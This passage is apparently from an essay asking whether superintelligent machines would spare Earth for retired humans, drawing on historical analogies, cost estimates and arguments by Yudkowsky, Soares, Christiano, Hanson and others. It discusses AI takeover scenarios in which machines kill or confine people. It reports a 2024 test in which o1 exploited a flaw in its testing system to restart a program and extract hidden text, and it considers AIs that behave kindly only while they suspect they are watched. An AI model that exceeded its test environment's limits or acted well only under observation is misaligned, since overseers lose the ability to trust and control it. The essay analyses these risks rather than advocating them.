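Hanson's argument suggests that the samurai should have been fairly safe. They were very well integrated, and many of the officials who abolished their stipends were samurai themselves. Other property owners might have worried about the precedent, but property law survived, and in the same decade the government gave farmers firmer legal titles to their land. It could treat the samurai as a special case because they were clearly expensive and no longer necessary. The samurai received compensation, and many found work as officials, teachers or policemen. Retired humans could not find other work if machines had made their work worthless.

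Native Americans had stronger legal claims, since many tribes held their reservations under treaties with the United States. The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the president to divide reservations into private plots, and the government opened much of the remaining land to settlers. In 1903, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty without the tribe's consent. The government held the private plots in trust, at first for 25 years, so that owners could not sell them and states could not tax them. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for owners they considered competent, and many of these owners then sold their land or lost it for unpaid taxes. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

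This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from machines. American courts went on protecting settlers' property, including land that had recently belonged to tribes. The two groups were distinct enough that settlers had little reason to fear Congress would divide up their farms next. Native Americans also lost much of their land through sales and taxes rather than by force. Retired humans who received Earth in private plots could lose it the same way, particularly if they had to pay a rising land tax from a fixed income.

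American pensioners have a weaker legal claim than the tribes had. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them. Yet Congress has mostly protected people who already receive a pension. When Social Security ran short of money in 1983, Congress delayed one benefit increase and began to tax some benefits. But it raised the retirement age only for younger workers, and phased in the change over decades.

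Pensioners are safer than the samurai and Native Americans were, because pensioners vote in large numbers and the workers who fund their pensions expect to grow old too. A worker who voted to abolish pensions would be giving up his own, and might have to support his parents in the meantime. No farmer in Japan expected to become a samurai, and the conscript army could defeat the samurai who resisted. Few settlers expected to live on a reservation, and many Native Americans could not vote until after Congress made them all citizens in 1924.

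The Gulf citizens whom Moravec took as a model are protected because their rulers need their loyalty. The rulers rely on them as officials and officers, and they could become a dangerous opposition. This gives the rulers a reason to treat them well even though Drago and Laine's reasoning implies neglect, since the citizens have little power to vote the rulers out and the rulers don't depend on their work for income. Foreigners do most of the work but receive much less, and the state can deport them. Doing most of the work is therefore neither enough to secure generous treatment nor necessary for it. A ruler with machines for officials and soldiers would have less reason to buy anyone's loyalty.

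Retired humans could not count on being able to threaten the machines, so they would need the machines to expect to be in their position one day. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that appears in *Futurist Cinema*, a listing of abstracts, Hanson concedes that ems do not expect to become human, but adds that retired ems are vulnerable in similar ways. Machines may go out of date much faster than people grow old, and a machine that expects newer ones to overtake it has a good reason to support a rule against robbing anyone who can no longer compete. The same rule could protect humans. Machines that could keep upgrading themselves would have much less reason to support it.

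## What would sparing Earth cost, and why would machines pay?

If the law stopped protecting retired humans, they might still survive because Earth would hardly be worth taking. It is a small planet, and machines with the rest of the solar system to use might lose little by sparing it. How much they would lose depends on what they want and what else they can reach.

### The price of one planet

By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, so the fraction it receives is

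(π × 6,371²) ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Machines that wanted only sunlight could leave Earth its share and lose almost nothing.

Machines that want matter would give up more by sparing Earth. Those that needed rock and metal would start with the rocky planets, and Earth has about half of those planets' combined mass. The whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. Machines that had used up the asteroids and the other rocky planets would therefore give up a great deal by sparing Earth. The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, and Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. But the Sun is hard to mine and, like Jupiter, consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. If machines learned to extract the Sun's heavier elements, which total thousands of times Earth's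 mass, they would give up relatively little by sparing Earth.

Taking the whole Earth apart against its own gravity would require about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, which the Sun gives off in about a week. Using only the sunlight that falls on Earth, machines would need about 45 million years. They would therefore need enormous collectors in space first, and taking Mercury apart would require less than a hundredth as much energy. Building the collectors might not delay them for long. If machines began with a million tonnes of equipment and doubled it every year, within 53 years they would need more matter than Earth contains.

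Machines could also make Earth uninhabitable without touching it. They might surround the Sun with a shell or swarm of collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. If they built it inside Earth's orbit, the planet would go dark and freeze, while waste heat from one built farther out would warm Earth. A complete shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating equally from both sides, would send Earth about as much heat as sunlight already does and raise the average temperature by at least 60 °C.

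If machines built a shell of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit, they would have to leave a gap that followed the planet around the Sun to spare it. Near the Sun, the gap would have to be much wider than Earth, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth and light from every part of it has to get through. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, the gap would be about 1.25 million kilometres across. About one part in 2,300 of the Sun's light would escape through it, roughly a million times as much as Earth receives. The machines could catch the rest with more collectors farther out, so the loss could still be tiny, but they would have to design the whole system to accommodate one planet.

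If the machines wanted the Sun's matter more than its light, they might take the Sun apart. To save Earth, they would then have to supply it with light, not just leave it alone. This would also take few resources, since fusing about four trillionths of the Sun's mass would replace Earth's sunlight for a billion years. But people would depend on the machines for that light and would die if the machines stopped supplying it.

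Keeping people alive takes far less energy than keeping Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives about 200,000 times as much from the Sun. Growing food would take more than 800 gigawatts because crops waste most of the light that falls on a field, but machines that only wanted to keep humans alive would still not need to preserve Earth.

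### Would the machines lose interest?

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber writes that he expects machines to leave Earth because space, though hostile to people, suits robots and offers many more resources than "our thin film of biosphere". Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed a neural network that phones later used for speech recognition, recalls deciding as a boy to build an AI smarter than himself, so that he could retire and let it solve the problems he couldn't. He thinks some AIs may stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but he expects most to be more interested in what they can do in space.

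Schmidhuber finds reassurance in the machines' indifference to people and does not count on their kindness. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed" because users will give their AIs many different goals. In the BCG interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, just as politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He adds that people are smarter than ants but have not killed them off, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

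However, people don't check for ants' nests before pouring the foundations of a house. Ants survive this because builders use only a little of the land, and they would die out if builders used all of it.

Schmidhuber's forecasts suggest that machines would use a great deal of matter and energy. He wrote in the 2017 essay that robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond "will transform the solar system". In a speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he noted how much of the Sun's light misses Earth and added, "It's not going to stay like that." He says in organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that AIs will go where most of the resources are to build more and bigger AIs. Machines with that goal would have a use for Earth's matter too, and would be collecting the light that Earth depends on.

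In *The Limits to AIs*, Ugo Bardi says he thinks machines compete with people for land now but will find much better energy in space, and may then leave most of Earth to humans. He expects a boundary like the treeline between forest and grass. Trees stop at the treeline because they can't grow beyond it, but machines already work very well on Earth, so the comparison holds only if something keeps them from coming back.

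Machines also do not have to find Earth interesting to want what is in it. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans evolved with little interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but still dug giant pit mines because they wanted metal.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 post that the size of the solar system is not enough to protect Earth. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to do it. Machines that left a gap in their solar collectors for Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else they wanted, and they would accept that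 loss only if they valued something on Earth.

Yudkowsky argued that even a generous person has to choose where the money goes. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out before he had paid for three billion things, and he could spend it on far more things than that.

The supplement applies the same reasoning to chimpanzees. Many people like chimpanzees and few hate them, but they are endangered because people want land and wood. People have taken the chimpanzees' forest even though they already had plenty of other territory. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* concludes that an AI could likewise have both Earth and everything else, so it would need a reason to leave Earth alone.

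Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for machines that stop once they have enough. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 test, OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made the copy print the text.

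Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine with many goals will always want more resources if even one of those goals can never be completely satisfied. People stop wanting more oxygen when they have enough, but they go on wanting other things. Even a machine whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could use extra resources to make sure the car was red and defend it from anyone with blue paint.

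This makes it unlikely that the machines would spare Earth simply because they had all the resources they wanted. But they might still give up some resources for something they cared about, just as many people who always want more money still give some of it away.

Yudkowsky and Soares think even an easily satisfied AI might kill everyone at the beginning, because it would start expanding from Earth and the simplest way into space would be to use up the materials around it. This is a reason to doubt that people would ever reach a comfortable retirement, but a weaker one once the machines are established in space and have left Earth in good condition.

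### A slight concern for humans

Machines would give up so little by sparing Earth that even very slight concern for humans might be enough to make them do it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued this in an exchange with Soares in *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares's post describes an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It could take the Sun's energy, letting Earth freeze, and burn everything alive on the planet as fuel. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

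Earth's living things would matter as fuel only to an AI that had not yet reached the Sun. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release less energy than the Sun gives off in a ten-thousandth of a second.

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans. He thought the main drawback of sparing them was delay, because very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate. Keeping Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by roughly a month.

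That guess is reasonable for machines that want to reach distant galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, a ship leaving today at nearly the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. This limit shrinks by about one light year every year, so the volume inside it shrinks each year by about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay would put about one part in 66 billion of that volume out of reach.

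People pay more than this for things they barely care about. Christiano estimated a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and thought most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected an AI to have messy preferences too, which would give it many ways to care a little about the civilization that made it.

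He did not find this very comforting, and still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He considered conflict among AIs the most likely cause. When so little is at stake for an AI, a slight preference against people is also enough to decide the outcome. An AI might dislike humans, be impatient to expand, or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre.

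Soares accepted that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But if it replaced people with an improved imitation, he would not count that as human survival. He compared such an AI to people who set out to preserve nature and then alter it to end the suffering of wild animals.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first one that asks for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. It might decide that bodies need too much matter and move everyone's digitized brains into a simulation.

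Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. An AI that wanted to please people could avoid many of them by asking people what they wanted. Most would presumably say they did not want to become an improved imitation. Asking would work less well if the AI changed people gradually, with their agreement at each step, into something they would have refused to become at the start.

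A commenter under Soares's post suggests a motive that fits retirement better. AIs that learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings without being fond of them. They would feel no urge to create humans if none existed, but would leave existing humans alone. Such machines would have to decide what belongs to people, though not what is good for them, because people would still freeze if the machines respected their bodies but took their sunlight. The commenter concedes that humanity might get only a virtual world in "a tiny corner of existence".

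If machines cared slightly about people, the outcome would therefore depend on what exactly they cared about. Machines that cared only whether people lived could house them elsewhere, using far fewer resources than sparing Earth would take. People would keep the planet only if the machines also cared about people's freedom or attachment to home.

Even machines that wished people well might want to supervise them. Soares thought it would be easier to kill people than to watch for every attempt to build a rival. Another commenter replied that machines could run several superintelligent police for each human without using much energy compared with what people's bodies use. People might then keep the whole Earth but live under permanent guard, without the right to build advanced computers.

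### Something to sell

The limit on wages also applies if people try to buy their sunlight instead of relying on the machines' kindness, since machines won't pay people more for something than it costs to make it themselves. Yudkowsky compares the plan to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie that he can buy for less elsewhere. He thinks it would be odd if people could use Earth's sunlight to make more of what the machines value than a superintelligence could.

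Soares adds that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He thinks people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful.

Soares considers it plausible that an AI would record the state of people's brains and sell the recordings to distant alien civilizations, which might run them in a kind of zoo. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, he and Yudkowsky call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI. But an AI with a good recording can copy it as often as it likes, and has no commercial reason to keep the original people alive. People would keep Earth only if a buyer insisted on it and could verify it from many light years away.

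### Being watched

Machines might also spare Earth out of caution, if they suspected somebody stronger was testing them. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to be kind.

Suppose that sparing Earth costs the AI an amount c, that the reward for passing the test is R, and that the AI thinks the probability of being in a test is p. Sparing Earth is worthwhile if

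p × R > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose that sparing Earth means giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of everything the AI could use. If the reward for sparing Earth during a test is worth a millionth of everything, the AI should spare Earth if it thinks there is more than about one chance in 2,200 that somebody is testing it. If the reward is worth as much as everything, one chance in two billion is enough.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that somebody else might run the opposite test and reward AIs that waste nothing. An AI would have to guess which kind of test was more common. Some AIs would also not want the reward, because a prize inside a simulation would not help them change the real universe. Humans can offer these tests only if they keep control in at least some possible futures, so people who had already lost control could not arrange them.

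Christiano also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, an argument for kindness that applies even if no one is watching the AI. In a big enough universe, many distant civilizations may face similar choices and reason about them in similar ways. An AI might treat its own decision as evidence of theirs, and do a little for what they value, expecting them to do the same for what it values. Soares replied that this had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

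A cautious AI would do whatever it thought the observer wanted. Human testers would presumably demand that people live freely on Earth, but aliens might accept a small reserve or have no opinion about humans. The AI's good behaviour might also end as soon as it became confident that nobody was watching.

### Curiosity and ancestry

Scientific interest might last only while there was something left to learn. Schmidhuber expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life while they don't fully understand it, but he does not say what they would do with it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that machines would need to feel fascination to do science. Machines that did feel it could build minds more interesting to study than human ones.

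Machines that were curious about humans would also not necessarily leave them free. A machine studying human behavior might keep a few thousand people, and might learn more by interfering in their lives than by leaving them alone. Moravec expected machines to satisfy their curiosity about humans mainly with simulations.

Respect for ancestors might secure more for humans, since machines that honoured their makers could want them to be comfortable. But people mostly honour their own ancestors with graves and photographs, which take far fewer resources than a planet. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history might keep human brains "in amber", or a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

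*Epistle to the successor*, a plea addressed to a future AI, gives a more practical reason for keeping the original. It asks the AI to spare Earth's living things because the AI will know much more later and may then regret having destroyed them. Bringing them back might be possible but could take more resources than preserving them. This reason is strongest early on, while the AI's records are incomplete, and weakens as they improve. The plea adds that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI, though that would matter only if the AI still wanted something from them.

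## Would competition among machines end the arrangement?

Even if most machines were willing to leave Earth alone, the others might come to outnumber them through a process like natural selection. A machine, its copies and the machines it builds form a lineage, and lineages differ in the goals they pass on. A lineage that uses more matter and energy can build more machines, so it grows faster. If no authority restrains the fast growers, lineages that leave resources unused, including those that leave Earth alone, will become a shrinking share of all machines.

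Given enough time, a small advantage in growth lets one lineage far outgrow another. If two lineages start at the same size and one grows faster by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, it will be about 10 per cent larger after a thousand years and about 22,000 times as large after a hundred thousand.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition leads to an outcome almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them, and they tended to win fights over territory. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse fed, and most people would probably not have chosen the change. Modern life may hide this competitive pressure because technology changes too fast for any one way of living to drive out the rest.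 If technology eventually levelled off, there would be enough time for selection to have that effect.

A slow-growing machine lineage that held the solar system could keep Earth safe even if it became a tiny part of the machine population. Competition would end the arrangement only if some faster-growing lineage wanted to take what slower ones hold and was able to do so.

### The race outward

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modeled how selection would shape colonists spreading between the stars. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star with usable resources, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. He assumed that colonists' values vary, that each colony can act on its own values, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. After enough generations, the colonists at the leading edge descend from whoever moved outward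 fastest.

Each colony there acts as if it were maximizing its average speed, which is the distance its seeds fly divided by the time from one landing to the next. It also has to replace itself, so at least one of its seeds must survive:

survivors = resources gathered ÷ (cost of a seed × seeds launched per survivor) ≥ 1.

At the leading edge, exactly one of each colony's seeds survives on average. If two survived, a rival could launch sooner or aim farther, lose more seeds, still replace itself, and pull ahead. Colonies therefore use all their resources to keep their place. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion would survive the trip, a seed built to be twice as penetrating would have one chance in a million, and a colony would devote up to a million times as many resources to it.

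Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens, and the model allows a colonization wave to have passed through our region long ago without touching our solar system. The model therefore does not show that the machines would take Earth. They would skip anything that yields a slow return, which might include Earth because lifting its matter into space takes so much energy.

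He also finds that seeds leave an oasis only when growth there starts to slow. If the earliest colonists followed the same strategy, they would develop the easy resources of the solar system before leaving it. The pressure on Earth would then come early, from machines nearby.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also considers colonists who stay behind. Leaving a few at an oasis diverts so little from the race to colonize that selection works only weakly against it, and they could soon fill the surrounding region. Because he expects settlers to be able to hold an oasis with little effort, the habits of the first ones to stay, which could be fairly arbitrary, might determine what happens there for a very long time. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. If those assumptions fit the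 solar system, a great deal depends on which machines settle it first, and people may have some influence over that.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition among digital minds could eliminate play, humour and art. These activities take time and energy, and may have survived in humans partly because they helped people show off their health and wit. Uploads and AIs that can copy and edit themselves might not need to show off in this way, so minds that only worked could outcompete the rest. In a worse case, minds would hand over one function after another to specialized programs until nobody conscious remained, while the economy kept growing. Bostrom offered these as possibilities, not forecasts.

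Competition among machines could eliminate their fondness for humans, since that fondness uses resources without helping them compete. They might stop caring about humans long before any of them attacked Earth.

### Is space big enough?

One might hope that space is so large that machines would never need to compete for a single planet. But if machines keep growing by a fixed percentage, their demand eventually outruns the space they can reach. Suppose they start by using one star's worth of resources, double their demand every century, and expand in every direction at the speed of light. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. After *t* years, the machines want 2^(*t*/100) stars and can have reached

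0.004 × (4/3) × π × *t*³ ≈ 0.0168 × *t*³ stars.

| Years | Stars wanted | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 17 million |
| 2,000 | 1.0 million | 134 million |
| 2,800 | 268 million | 368 million |
| 2,900 | 537 million | 409 million |

Demand overtakes supply after about 2,850 years. After a thousand years the machines still have more than 16,000 stars for every one they want. But the sphere's percentage growth keeps slowing, from about 3 per cent a year after the first century to 0.3 per cent after the first thousand years, while demand grows by about 0.7 per cent every year.

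This calculation overestimates how many stars the machines can reach, because the galaxy is flat. Most of the stars in our part of it lie in a layer roughly 1,000 light years thick, so machines that have gone 500 light years up or down find few new stars beyond that. If the layer has uniform density and nothing lies outside it, demand overtakes supply about two centuries earlier, after roughly 2,640 years.

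Changing the growth rate only changes when the problem occurs. Growth ten times slower would delay it by a few tens of thousands of years. Bostrom (2009) noted that the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year over the previous three decades. At that rate, the machines would run out of stars in under 500 years once they had grown enough to need a whole star, which is about 44 doublings from the energy humanity uses now.

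New territory can't absorb steady growth forever, so machines must eventually grow more slowly, use what they have more efficiently, or take from one another. Machines near the centre, where Earth is, would have neighbours on every side, like Moravec's Exes behind the frontier. This argument doesn't establish when Earth would be lost.

### One law for every machine

A sufficiently powerful authority could stop the race. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship or one very powerful machine. A singleton could forbid anyone to touch Earth, or compensate lineages for what they lost by sparing it. The selection argument would then fail, because it holds only if no authority restrains the fast growers. But a singleton strong enough to protect Earth from every other machine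 could also take Earth for itself, and Bostrom points out that a singleton could be bad.

Hanson argues that while the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after any colony that breaks the rules. Once that growth slows and the colonists are far enough away, it can no longer control them. An authority over all machines would therefore have to exist before they scattered. Protecting Earth might require much less, since a government that ruled only the solar system could keep local machines off the planet whatever happened at the frontier, though it would still need to deal with colonists who came back.

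Such a government would also have to last. Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government that survived for a million years would last for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. AI might make a government much more durable, because an AI need not die, can keep exact copies of its goals, and can return to an earlier version if those goals drift. If every lineage did this, there would also be less variation for selection to act on.

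Independent lineages might make a treaty instead. Assadi gives the example of Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system without the state's help. But each fisher gained from preventing overfishing, whereas a treaty to spare Earth would mainly benefit humans, and a lineage that saw another break it might lose nothing. The treaty would be stronger as part of the shared law that Hanson expects machines to want for themselves.

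Rivals might build "treaty bots" to enforce the agreement, like the jointly trusted machine that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, but each builder would have to be sure that the others had not hidden a flaw in the design. Assadi describes a 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, to write software that seemed to verify nuclear warheads honestly while secretly cheating. The winning program changed how much data the inspection compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. More capable machines might be better at both finding and inventing such tricks.

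Assadi thinks competition is hard to escape without a world government, strong coordination or a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a world government, a 50 per cent chance of strong coordination without one, and a 50 per cent chance of a strong defensive advantage without either. The chance of having none of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Anyone who accepts these estimates and thinks an evolutionary future would be inevitable in that case must give it at least that probability. Humans could still lose Earth if one of the three conditions held, or keep it if none did.

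### Holding on without stopping the race

A lineage that could easily defend its territory could keep it even if its rivals outgrew it. Hanson expects this between the stars, where an invasion would usually use more resources than it captured. But his argument depends on distance, and the asteroid belt is roughly a hundred thousand times nearer to Earth than the nearest star beyond the Sun, so machines there could reach the planet easily. Hanson also allows that long-range weapons might destroy a settlement without capturing it. Such an attack on Earth would kill the people there even if the attacker gained nothing.

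Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many chances to act. Colonists who travelled very far in one trip would go through few generations, and competition might push them towards different strategies. This weakens the argument at the frontier, but less so near Earth, where machines could keep copying and redesigning themselves without going anywhere.

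Some astronomers have expected successful civilizations to stop growing. Michael Papagiannis, whom Hanson quotes, thought the vast distances between stars would leave only civilizations that had replaced material growth with other goals. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves, and that the survivors would be the least likely to build empires. Bostrom notes that people in rich countries now have far fewer children than Malthus would have predicted, which shows that wealth need not lead to endless growth. But he adds that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, so this behaviour may not last.

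For the arrangement to last, almost every machine lineage would have to stop growing permanently. If lineages with a millionth of all resources kept doubling their share every century while the rest stopped growing, they would equal all the others combined after about 2,000 years, provided they could find or seize enough to keep growing. Sagan and Newman would reply that such lineages destroy themselves first, but those lineages might destroy Earth as well.

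Sparing one planet might also take too little from a lineage for selection to notice. Suppose a lineage gives up Earth's tiny share of sunlight, about 4.5 parts in ten billion. When it has doubled in size, the loss is half as large a part of its resources, then a quarter, and so on. The total effect over any number of doublings is less than

4.5 × 10^-10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 9 × 10^-10,

or about a billionth. Even a lineage that gave up half of its starting material to spare Earth would be only one doubling behind a rival that took everything, and would stay one doubling behind. The loss could be serious early on, but it would not keep growing.

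This is a good reason to think that lineages which spare Earth could survive, but a weaker reason to think that Earth itself would, because a single lineage that doesn't spare it may be enough to destroy the arrangement. If a thousand lineages can reach Earth, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of taking it, the chance that none does is about 37 per cent.

Friendly lineages would have to guard Earth as well as leave it alone, and guarding it would take more resources as their rivals grew stronger. Growing from one star to as many stars as the galaxy contains takes about 37 doublings. By then, a guardian that grew 1 per cent more slowly than its rivals would be 23 per cent smaller than they were. One that grew 10 per cent more slowly would be one-thirteenth their size. The burden would depend on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack.

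### The high ground

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would endanger humanity. According to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022), Deudney expects colonies around the solar system to grow apart in their values and even their bodies, until no common government could hold them together. Earth would be especially vulnerable in the conflicts that followed, because it lies at the bottom of a deep gravity well and its enemies could redirect asteroids towards it.

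An object falling to Earth from far away arrives at 11.2 kilometres a second or more, so each kilogram carries at least 63 million joules, about 15 times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Defenders on the ground have to use at least that much energy per kilogram to send anything the other way. A patient attacker may need to give an asteroid only a small push, because changing its speed by two centimetres a second moves it by about the radius of the Earth in ten years. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would release roughly 68,000 megatons, more than a thousand times as much as the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

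A retirement arrangement gives machines this high ground from the start. A lineage that wanted Earth's matter could bombard the surface without losing much of that matter. Even a lineage that wanted nothing from Earth might threaten it to win concessions from another lineage that cared about humans.

Deudney would keep humanity on Earth for at least the next few centuries. Fenwick objects that Deudney says too little about the coercion this would require. That coercion would have to stop machines as well as people from leaving, much as de Garis's Terrans try to do. Fenwick also says Deudney's book pays little attention to AI and digital people, who may be the most likely settlers. Fenwick doubts that a war in space would kill everyone, since the winners would survive, but this offers retired humans little reassurance if the winners are machines.

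*Dark Skies* (2023), an opponent's review of the book, finds little support for Deudney's prediction that his policies would turn out better than his adversaries'. Émile Torres drew on Deudney's work in a Nautilus article and concluded that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such doubts could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

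Deudney may also be too pessimistic about government. A radio message reaches Neptune in about four hours. News took weeks to travel the length of the United States in 1787, when the country adopted a federal constitution, so distance alone would not prevent a government from covering the solar system. But fast machines might experience four hours as a very long time, and a government would still need enough force to stop an attack that had already begun.

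### Who would guard Earth?

Assadi mentions the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers were safe from farmers for as long as ships could not reach them. After Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858, the number of Great Andamanese fell from several thousand to fewer than a hundred by 1931, largely because of disease. On North Sentinel Island, in the same group, people still live by hunting and gathering. They drive visitors away with bows and arrows, which would not stop a navy, but the Indian government also protects them by forbidding anyone to come near.

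India gives up very little by banning visits to one small island, but the ban depends on a state that is much stronger than any intruder and continues to want the islanders left in peace. Some intruders still get through, including an American missionary whom the islanders killed in 2018. The islanders survived that failure of enforcement, but a single failure could destroy Earth if it let a machine direct an asteroid at the planet.

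The arrangement can survive competition among machines only if someone is able and willing to enforce the exception for Earth indefinitely. A machine guarding Earth could stay willing to protect it by keeping its own goals fixed. But it would also have to keep up with rivals that redesigned themselves freely, and its goals might change each time it redesigned itself. This problem would ease if technology stopped improving, because the guardian could then stop changing too. It would still need enough resources to resist every rival within reach.

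## Would people want to stay retired?

A guardian strong enough to protect Earth from every other machine could also do as it liked with the people living there. Some people would find that power intolerable however well the guardian treated them, and others might run out of things worth doing. If enough of them chose to become machines instead, the arrangement would end because too few humans would be left.

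### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if computers took control and people were lucky, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even this outcome would be a disaster, because people kept as pets would not be free.

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices. Pettit calls this non-domination. Power is arbitrary if whoever holds it can use it without regard to the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A slave whose master never gives an order is therefore still unfree, although on a more familiar view she is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants. A citizen who pays taxes may be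 free, because she and others can challenge the tax and vote out the government that imposed it.

Sparrow argues that, by this definition, a superintelligent machine would dominate people even if it never interfered with them, because it could interfere in almost anything they did and they could not stop it. Its kindness would make interference less likely, but people would still have no say. Sparrow also applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people to try to please the machine, as dogs try to please their owners, for fear that it might turn against them.

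Moravec's pensioners would have no employer and no need to earn a living, so on the familiar view of freedom they would be freer than almost anyone alive today. Pettit would consider them free only if nobody could take their pension away at will.

One reply is that a constitution could remove the arbitrary power. Sparrow considers a machine whose designers guarantee that it will never want to harm people. He thinks this is not enough, because the machine could still harm them if it wanted to. He says its design would have to make such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose this on a superintelligence, and warns that a machine's permanently fixed idea of human interests might be wrong. He also questions whether something with such limits would be an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, responds to the last point that most people can't form a genuine desire to torture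 a child for fun, and they are still agents.

Moravec's robot companies come closer to meeting Sparrow's demand than a merely friendly machine would. Voters write the law into the companies, can revise it, and can fine or dissolve a company that misbehaves. As long as that control works, the companies' power is not arbitrary. But companies that steered their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", as Moravec expected, could also steer the voters who enforce the constitution. Those voters could get every result they voted for without controlling anything, and they would see no reason to complain because they wouldn't know that the companies had changed their minds.

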